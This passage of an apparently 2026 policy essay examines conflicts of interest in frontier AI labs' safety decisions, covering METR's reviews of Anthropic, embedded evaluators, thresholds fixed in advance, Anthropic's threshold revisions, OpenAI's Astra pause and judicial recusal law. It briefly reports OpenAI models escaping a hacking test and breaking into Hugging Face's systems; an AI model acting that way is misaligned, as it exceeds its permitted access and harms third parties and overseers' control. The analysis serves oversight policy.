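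Reviewing an AI lab also differs from inspecting a factory because a holistic judgment of risk is harder to repeat than a measurement at a chimney. The closest equivalent to measuring the chimney again would be for a second team to rerun a random sample of the tests behind a safety case, or to reread a sample of the transcripts that the first team relied on.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay, and many collect their fees from the borrowers they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

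A study by Griffin and Tang, also from 2011, found a similar conflict inside a single agency. They looked at ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of other debts. The agency's surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Employing more careful people elsewhere in an organization therefore does not help if the people closest to the client make the final judgment.

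Reforms have mostly left the payment arrangement unchanged. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change auditors periodically, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not require this. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required upfront payment for ratings but did not change who paid. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

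### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, wrote in 2025 that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some had given it free access to models and computing credits. It therefore depends on the labs mainly for access, without which it could not do its work.

In October 2025, METR carried out a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, METR asked for more evidence, and both organizations revised their documents several times. This exchange probably improved the final report, but it also meant that the public could not judge from that report how strong Anthropic's argument had been before outside criticism.

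METR (2026) then reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it published its review of the section on automated research in the February risk report. That review found the staff survey inadequate as evidence, and its terms appear in an appendix.

A mutual nondisclosure agreement covered the material, so METR had to submit the review to Anthropic before publishing it. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and allowed METR to publish the review, which disagreed with much of Anthropic's reasoning.

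That is good evidence of how Anthropic behaved in this case, but a veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it. A reviewer who knows about the veto may soften a criticism, perhaps without noticing. Nothing in the review suggests that METR did this. The terms also let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so Anthropic could not have suppressed the review quietly. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

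METR also handled revisions more openly than in the 2025 pilot. It published one review of the risk report as it stood and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended that readers use the first, which shows what the reviewers found before Anthropic corrected anything.

METR's review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. METR began on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered the finished reviews on April 27. By then the public had been using the model for months. METR also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep its supporting evidence out of the public report.

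### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR tried different terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. Each also gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

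The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public explanation. If a company had done so, readers might never have learned that it took part.

Companies could also redact or anonymize confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed several interesting supporting details without saying where. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about which redactions were important enough to mention.

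METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It had set a high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, but a wish to keep a company's goodwill can influence such close decisions. One reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

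METR wrote that it stood by its conclusions despite these pressures. Outsiders should treat this self-assurance as they would a lab's. METR's admissions deserve more weight, since it gained nothing obvious from telling readers that it had been lenient about some redactions.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers reviewers better terms than METR had for the February report. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They see the whole risk report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment on its evidence and reasoning, name any claims they disagree with, and judge whether its redactions were reasonable.

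Anthropic has to arrange an independent review only if a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with the report. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that the public version omits this much. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version omits too much.

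The company has more control over the threshold, because the duty to seek an outside opinion applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed it. If Cotra thinks a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic disagrees, the duty does not apply, even though an outsider could help to resolve that disagreement.

The Trust provides a way around this problem. Since April 29, 2026, it has been able to request a review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. This is an improvement on letting executives choose, because the trustees hold no equity. But The Next Web reported that the trustees had not requested a review by the time of the August risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged them to request one next time.

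METR still published reviews of two sections of the August report. This is evidence that Anthropic will cooperate without being forced to, though future management might be less willing.

Under section 3.6, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report at that point. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. The policy does not oblige anyone to delay a model or reconsider a decision if the reviewer disagrees. Anthropic intends reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees, so a bad review would mainly embarrass the company.

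The policy also provides for another outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A company that followed every step could pass that review even if it reached the wrong conclusion.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse and called for slower progress. He proposed that every frontier lab give a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and examine how it trained its models.

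The case for this arrangement is that examining a finished model is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a dangerous model could do harm inside a company long before its release. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal gaps in them. Apollo Research is itself an evaluator and has been preparing to do this work, so it stands to gain if labs accept the argument. Outsiders can still assess the argument on its merits, and it is strong.

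Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work under these terms. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and in early discussions with several others. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and could publish its findings without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic supplied equipment and office space but could require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had therefore obtained much of the change in publication terms it had requested in the spring.

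OpenAI moved in the same direction, but not as far. On November 16, it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

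An evaluator who works inside a lab gets better information but may become loyal to the staff they see every day. Gujarat's old audit system limited how long a firm could audit one plant, but most audits were still unreliable. Rotating evaluators would therefore probably not be enough without independent selection and some checking of their work.

### What the law requires

US state law does little to fill the gaps in these voluntary agreements. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and assessments of their models. SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how far, if at all, they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire any. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, presents regular use of independent evaluators as a step beyond both laws.

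The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is stricter, but it is voluntary. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this step if a model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one, or if they have looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. None of these rules gives an evaluator the power to stop a release.

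In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation that would go much further, requiring risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A negative finding could then have consequences that the lab did not choose, and the lab could no longer end an evaluator's access when the findings became inconvenient.

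Amodei argued that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wrote that a company that follows the law should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. This liability would give companies another reason to take a critical review seriously, since an injured person could ask in court why the company had ignored it.

Some critics object to the proposals because Amodei is the one making them. After the first essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's conflict of interest is a good reason not to let him decide the rules, but a weaker reason to reject rules that Congress would write and someone else would enforce. Outside evaluation would also limit his own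 company.

The details would matter, however. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that an earlier draft bill from the company, which leaked in October, was not clearly better than no law because it would have overridden so much state law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he strongly agreed with Amodei's later position on state law and liability, but still considered Anthropic's target safety standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, evaluators could confirm that a lab had kept all its commitments and the public would still be in danger.

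The proposals may not become law soon. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Objections to external review

Few people outside the labs know enough to evaluate a frontier model. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, assessed four companies in its pilot and agreed to work with OpenAI, so any blind spot it has would affect judgments about most of the industry. Assigning reviewers at random would achieve little with so few to choose from. Better pay might attract more reviewers. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed, partly because it paid well. Labs can also divide a report among specialists, as Anthropic's policy allows, so that nobody has to understand both biological weapons and automated research.

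Secrecy is a reasonable concern because some of the evidence could help an attacker or a competitor, but it is a stronger argument for external review than against it. Anthropic argues that because it cannot publish everything, it should let evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent and can say that a redaction affected its conclusion, even if it can't say what was redacted.

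Review also takes time, and a lab that waits may lose customers to one that does not. METR needed more than seven weeks to review one section of the February report. Evaluators who already work inside a lab could start before the model is finished, which would shorten the wait. A legal requirement for review would impose the same delay on competitors. Without one, the most careful lab bears the cost of waiting, and its executives have a financial reason to decide that this particular model does not need a review.

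One objection is that reviewers and lab staff belong to the same social circle. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks financial auditing standards would require many of METR's evaluators to recuse themselves. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with financial or family ties to the company, but not those who are friends with its staff.

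Gyges is right that these ties could influence METR's judgment, and METR could not rule that out by asking its staff how impartial they feel. But he goes too far in concluding that METR is not a meaningful check. METR published its criticisms of Anthropic's survey while the company held a veto. Those criticisms gave outsiders specific reasons to doubt the report, and outsiders could weigh those reasons without knowing about METR's friendships.

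His objection is stronger when METR agrees with a lab on a close question, because friendship could then have decided the answer. A second reviewer from outside that circle could recheck a random sample of METR's work, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' work in Gujarat. The second reviewer would probably know less about AI, but would only need to know enough to repeat part of the work.

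## Thresholds fixed in advance

External reviewers usually judge a lab's argument after the lab has made it. A lab can also limit its own discretion earlier by writing down, before a test, what result would count as dangerous and what it would do in response.

Suppose a model solves 7 of 50 hacking tasks. If nobody has agreed on a limit, a reviewer who wants to release the model may sincerely conclude that 10 would be worrying and 7 is not. If the lab had recorded a limit of 6 a month earlier, she could still argue that 6 was too low, but she would have to do so openly and explain why she hadn't thought so before. A limit fixed in advance stops her from quietly choosing a standard that gives the answer she wants, whether or not she notices her own bias, so it avoids the main weakness of introspection.

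### Evidence from hiring and research

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) studied how people choose standards when they already know whom the standards will favor. Participants evaluated a man or a woman applying for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise, and others had more formal education. Participants saw the same strengths in the men and the women, but they decided that the job required whichever strengths the man had.

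Someone who reasons like this can describe every applicant accurately and still discriminate. If she checks her descriptions for prejudice, she will find none, because the bias lies in how much weight she gives to education or street experience. In the last of the three studies, participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender did not discriminate.

These were laboratory studies with imaginary applicants. Committing to criteria early also would not stop an evaluator from choosing ones that men usually meet. Similarly, an executive who owns shares in a lab knows that strict thresholds could cost her money, and she might favor lenient ones from the start. But if she sets them early enough, she doesn't yet know which model they will delay or how much she would have to loosen them to avoid the delay.

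Medical researchers have tried this on a larger scale. Since 2000, they have been able to register trials in a public US database and state the main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

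Over the same years, routine care for heart disease also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and journals tightened their reporting standards. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and trials with industry funding were no more likely to report a benefit.

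Their best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers running those trials could have chosen their main outcome afterward, their success rate might have been much closer to the earlier 57%.

A similar gap appears in psychology. Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

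That difference is too large to attribute to fixed criteria alone. Registered reports also prevent journals from rejecting studies for finding no effect, and researchers may choose this format for ideas they doubt. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often run because they distrust the original result. Even among the reports that tested new ideas, only half supported their first hypothesis.

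Registration can also fail if nobody enforces it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes each trial's researchers had specified beforehand. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and added 5.4 new outcomes without saying they were new. The team accepted disclosed changes but still found 58 trials that needed a correction. It wrote to the journals about all 58, and they published 23 of the letters.

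A lab's advance record will do little unless someone compares it with what the lab later does and can publicize any difference. The researchers in these trials had publicly registered their plans, and the journals had promised to follow reporting rules that forbid undisclosed changes.

This evidence is also difficult to apply to AI because a medical researcher usually hopes that a test will find something, whereas a lab that wants to release a model hopes that a test for dangerous abilities will find nothing. Careless testing can easily produce that result. A lab therefore has to fix in advance how hard its staff will try to bring out a model's abilities, as well as the score that counts as dangerous.

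### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance. It also dropped a rule about how much computing power to use in bringing out a model's abilities, and a fixed safety margin between current models and a threshold.

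Some later changes came shortly before the releases they affected. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the models the standard was meant for did not justify such protection. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

The policy has changed five times in 2026.

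| Version | Change to the thresholds | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 24) | Made them part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry | The overall risk depends on every developer, so one company cannot contain it alone |
| 3.1 (April 2) | Revised how to judge whether AI has automated research | To reflect the "underlying intent" better |
| 3.2 (April 29) | None | |
| 3.3 (May 26) | Revised the threshold for novel weapons | To match the threat of concern more closely |
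| 3.4 (July 8) | Revised the automated research threshold again | To settle whether it could apply when overall progress was steady or slowing |

The threshold for automated research has changed most. In early February it was replacing an entry-level researcher, and by April it was compressing two years of progress into one. The later standard is demanding because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, if better methods and more computing power would normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective.

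The July revision addressed a case the company had been debating, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. AI has then made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Under version 3.4, a model in this situation has not crossed this part of the threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to research.

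Anthropic reasons that in such a case the steady trend might continue, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up their own development. This distinction is sensible, and the comparison with past progress is also easier to check than an estimate of how fast the company would be moving without AI.

But the revision ruled out one way of crossing the threshold when the company was already close to it. According to Mowshowitz, the revision took effect on July 8, and the August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. In that report, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The dates do not show that anyone changed the wording to get that result. Anthropic may have found the problem when it tried to apply the old wording. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, and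 the company's staff might not be able to either.

Anthropic has changed which users its threshold for novel weapons concerns. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current version covers only chemical and biological weapons, and depends on whether a model can replace scarce human expertise. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have needed.

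Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help. He also expects labs to reword any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. He therefore takes their policies "seriously" but no longer literally. If he is right, outsiders can still learn from the policies what a lab worries about, but the policies do little to prevent bias in close cases, where a reviewer who wants to release a model is most likely to judge it harmless.

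Anthropic admits that the automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that can't define a threshold precisely can still decide beforehand which evidence to collect and what to do if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic had not done this for its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguard requirements for a kind of ability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

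Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but that under its new rules it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

This is reasonable insofar as strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's model is comparable and whether overall risk would rise, at a time when it may be losing customers to that rival. Safeguards slightly better than a careless competitor's could also be quite poor. The duty to announce the change is the most useful condition, because outsiders can see whether the company has met it.

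The clause was apparently still in effect in September 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and in September it still linked to the April 2025 version. It announced in August that it would revise the framework, but did not say whether it would keep the clause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says OpenAI was still working on a framework for its newer safety practices. OpenAI did not cite a competitor's model as a reason for releasing Astra.

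Anthropic's commitments about competitors mostly concern when it would delay its own models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model past the automated research threshold, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

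Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless, which is probably when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. Before 2026, it promised to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise because it feared the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped.

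Both new promises also depend on the threshold that Anthropic revised in April and July. If the company narrows the definition of automated research, it also narrows the circumstances in which it has promised to wait.

### OpenAI's decision in August 2026

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the clearest recent case of a lab following a threshold it had set in advance. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. OpenAI assessed Astra in August 2026 using the definition of Critical it had published almost 16 months earlier.

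OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra had Critical abilities. On August 7, a day after concluding that it could not rule them out, the company announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, after confirming that it met the threshold, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

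These steps had drawbacks for OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards, and estimates that monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, although Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI's finding was therefore to some extent against its own interest.

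The rule explains only part of what OpenAI did that summer. Some of its other models had recently escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI linked a two-week pause in some of its most advanced training to that incident, so it might have slowed down even without a written threshold. The threshold's effect is easier to see in the extra restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI added on August 7 because of its finding.

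The framework also gave the company no fixed standard for restarting, because it required safeguards that met a Critical standard without specifying that standard. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Instead, it wrote the new requirements after learning what Astra could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, and released Astra six days later.

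OpenAI had decided in advance when it would slow down, but not what it would need to do before it could continue. The new requirements may have been strict, and people who had just studied Astra were probably better able to write them than anyone had been in 2025. But those people were setting the standard for restarting while an important product was on hold.

OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). TNW also cited a Financial Times report that a few weeks earlier the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the work continues under its head of safety. The rule takes effect only when someone reports that a model has crossed a threshold, so whoever now does the assessments has to be willing to report it.

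### What an advance record could look like

Suppose a lab worries that its next model could break into company networks. Its staff decide that a model would be dangerous if it could solve 20% of a certain kind of hacking task. Before training ends, they agree to test the new model on 50 new tasks that an outside evaluator has written and kept secret. They also agree to give it their best tools and five attempts at each task.

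Because scores vary by chance, the obvious cut-off of 10 solved tasks (20% of 50) can miss a dangerous model. If a model has exactly a 20% chance of solving each task, and success on one doesn't affect the others, it will solve fewer than 10 about 44% of the time. With a cut-off of 6, the lab would miss such a model only about 5% of the time.

A lower cut-off also causes more false alarms. A less capable model with a 10% chance of solving each task would still solve at least 6 about 38% of the time. The lab has to decide how many unnecessary delays it will accept to avoid missing a dangerous model. It can decide more fairly before it knows which model it will be delaying.

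The staff set the threshold at 6 tasks and record what the lab must do if the model reaches it. If the model solves 6 or more, the lab will not release it until outside testers have spent two weeks trying and failing to get past its safeguards. If any tester succeeds, the lab must improve the safeguards and start the two weeks again. The staff also record that the original test can't be repeated, since a lab that could retest until it liked the score would have no real limit.

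The evaluator keeps a dated copy of the record. The lab can also publish a short code calculated from the record's text. The code would no longer match if anyone changed the text, so people could verify the record later without seeing the secret tasks in advance.

Before testing starts, the lab may change anything if it publishes its reasons. Once testing has started, it may still make the rules stricter, but it needs the evaluator's consent to relax them, and the relaxed rules apply only to the next model. If a task turns out to be faulty, the evaluator, without knowing whether the model solved it, decides whether to replace it.

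Suppose the model solves 7 tasks. Some of the staff argue that this is a false alarm, and they could easily be right. The lab still waits two weeks for the outside testers. That is a short delay if the model is dangerous, and the staff accepted the possibility of an annoying, unnecessary wait when they set the threshold at 6.

### When the rule turns out to be wrong

The main objection to fixing thresholds early is that people write them before they understand the technology. For example, Anthropic originally planned stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help, then decided that the threshold it had chosen did not justify them. It also required staff to test models every three months, which led them to run frequent tests when they could have been designing better ones.

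A fixed rule can also leave out the most important danger. OpenAI had mainly monitored the training and internal use it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. A test can become useless, and OpenAI feared this had happened to ExploitBench. If OpenAI's rules had allowed only that test, the company could not have built a new version to check Astra's score.

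Mowshowitz accepts that labs need to be able to change their rules, because a company that could never loosen a rule would never write a strict one. But he argues that the bar for changes should be much higher, especially when a change is prompted by something about to happen, and that labs should sometimes accept real disadvantages from following a rule they now consider foolish.

One way to make thresholds harder to change is to require a lab to publish its reasons. Anthropic already does this, recording each change in its policy and publishing the new version by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore criticize the July revision, which they couldn't have done if the company had quietly reinterpreted the old wording. But publishing reasons is a weak defense against motivated reasoning, which often produces persuasive arguments.

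Delaying any change that loosens a threshold until the next risk report would help more, because the people who write the change would have much less to gain for the current model. With such a delay, Anthropic would have judged its July models by the earlier wording and could have explained in the same report why it thought that wording was wrong. The drawback is that an outdated rule might hold up a harmless model for several months, and a competitor could release its own in that time.

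Outside consent could allow exceptions when waiting would do serious harm, for example if defenders urgently needed a model to repair security flaws. This would work only if the outsider understood the evidence and did not depend on the lab's goodwill. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about policy changes but does not need the Trust's approval.

These requirements should not delay changes that make a rule stricter. OpenAI tightened its security within days of its finding about Astra, and a mandatory delay would have been dangerous. But it isn't always clear whether a change makes a rule stricter. Anthropic described its April changes as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that some were substantive. Its new threshold for novel weapons covers some threats more precisely and may leave out others. A company that classifies its own changes could avoid the delay by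 calling a looser rule a clarification, so someone outside the company should decide which changes have to wait.

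## Recusal, divestment and disclosure

Outside reviewers and thresholds fixed in advance limit what a person with a financial stake can do. A lab could also separate the stake from the decision by having an executive who owns shares leave the decision to someone else (recusal) or sell the shares (divestment). Alternatively, she could keep the shares, make the decision and tell the people affected about her stake (disclosure). Courts and governments have long used all three, and their strictest rules apply whether or not the person feels biased.

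### Judges who own shares

A US federal judge who knows that she owns one share in a company cannot hear that company's case. Section 455 of title 28 of the United States Code, the main federal law on when judges must step aside, covers any ownership interest in a party, "however small". It also covers shares that belong to her husband or to a minor child living with them, and shares she manages for someone else. Most mutual funds are exempt. The two sides cannot waive this rule, even if they both trust her.

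If she discovers the shares after putting substantial work into the case, she can sell them and carry on, provided the outcome could not have affected them substantially.

Section 455 also has a broader rule, which requires a judge to step aside whenever her impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". This rule dates from 1974, when Congress made a reasonable outsider's view the test. Previously, a judge with ties to one side had to withdraw only if sitting would be improper "in his opinion".

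The judge usually still applies this test to herself, at least at first. A higher court can overrule her, but nobody reviews a Supreme Court justice's decision, so Justice Scalia could decide on his own whether to recuse himself over his hunting trip with Dick Cheney.

### A judge who searched his motives

In 2002, a West Virginia jury ordered the A.T. Massey Coal Company to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his mining companies. Two years later, while Massey was preparing to appeal, the state held an election for a seat on the court that would hear the case. Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin win it. That was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined, and three times as much as his own campaign committee. Benjamin won with about 53% of the vote.

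Caperton asked Benjamin three times to withdraw from the appeal, and he refused each time. He twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the $50 million verdict.

In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Benjamin should have stepped aside. Benjamin had searched his motives and found nothing improper. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority, "We do not question his subjective findings of impartiality and propriety." The majority asked whether an average judge in his position would be likely to be neutral, given ordinary human psychology. It concluded that the risk of bias was too high, without deciding whether Benjamin was actually biased.

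Kennedy favored an objective test partly because a judge's search of his own motives is private, so an appeals court cannot check it. If a fair trial depended on that search, a litigant would have no protection against a judge who had misread his own motives.

The Court had already ruled in 1927 that a village mayor in Ohio could not try a man for possessing alcohol when the mayor would receive $12 for a conviction and nothing for an acquittal. The problem in Benjamin's case was that a man with a great deal at stake had helped to choose his own judge, though Benjamin had no such payment to gain. Labs have a milder version of this problem when executives choose the people who advise them on whether a model is safe, as OpenAI's leadership does with its Safety Advisory Group.

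Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main dissent, objected that the majority's test was too vague and listed 40 questions it left open, starting with how much money is too much. He feared that losing litigants would accuse judges of bias in ordinary cases, and that these accusations would damage public confidence in the courts more than the occasional biased judge did. Kennedy replied that the facts were extreme and few cases would resemble them.

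Roberts' worry is a good argument for precise rules. Anyone can check whether a judge owns shares, whereas people will disagree about whether she owes someone too much gratitude. But a rule about shares would not have applied to Benjamin. A lab that wanted to cover friendship or gratitude as well as money would need a vaguer rule, and someone other than the affected executive would have to apply it.

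When the West Virginia court reheard the case without Benjamin, it ruled for Massey by four votes to one. This shows that requiring someone to step aside need not imply that their conclusion was wrong. Benjamin may still have been biased, since a biased judge can reach the right answer.

### Officials who own shares

Section 208 of title 18 makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take a substantial part in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest, even if they intend no favoritism. The law covers recommendations and advice as well as decisions. It also applies when the financial interest belongs to an employee's spouse, minor children, or any organization the employee serves as a director or trustee.

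An official can't clear herself of a conflict of interest by saying that she feels impartial. Whoever appointed her can grant a waiver in advance, but only after deciding that the interest is so small that it probably won't affect her work. The government can also exempt a member of an advisory committee if the need for that person's services outweighs the conflict.

Officials can often resolve a conflict of interest by selling the asset that creates it. If the government certifies that the sale is necessary, the official can postpone the capital gains tax by putting the proceeds into government bonds or a diversified fund. Without this provision, a large tax bill would be another reason to keep the asset.

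Recusal works only if somebody else can do the job. *United States v. Will* (1980) concerned federal judges' pay, so every federal judge had a stake in the outcome. The Supreme Court heard the case anyway, under an old principle that a judge with a conflict may sit if no judge without one is available. A lab that pays everyone in equity could make the same argument, but unlike the judges, it would have created the conflict itself by choosing how to pay its staff.

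### Why disclosure alone is weak

Disclosure is the least disruptive of the three remedies because everyone keeps both their job and their shares. It is meant to let other people discount what a conflicted person tells them. This works only if they know roughly how much to discount and the conflicted person does not become more biased after disclosing.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely gave each participant a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. In one group, participants learned that their adviser would profit from a high estimate.

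| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
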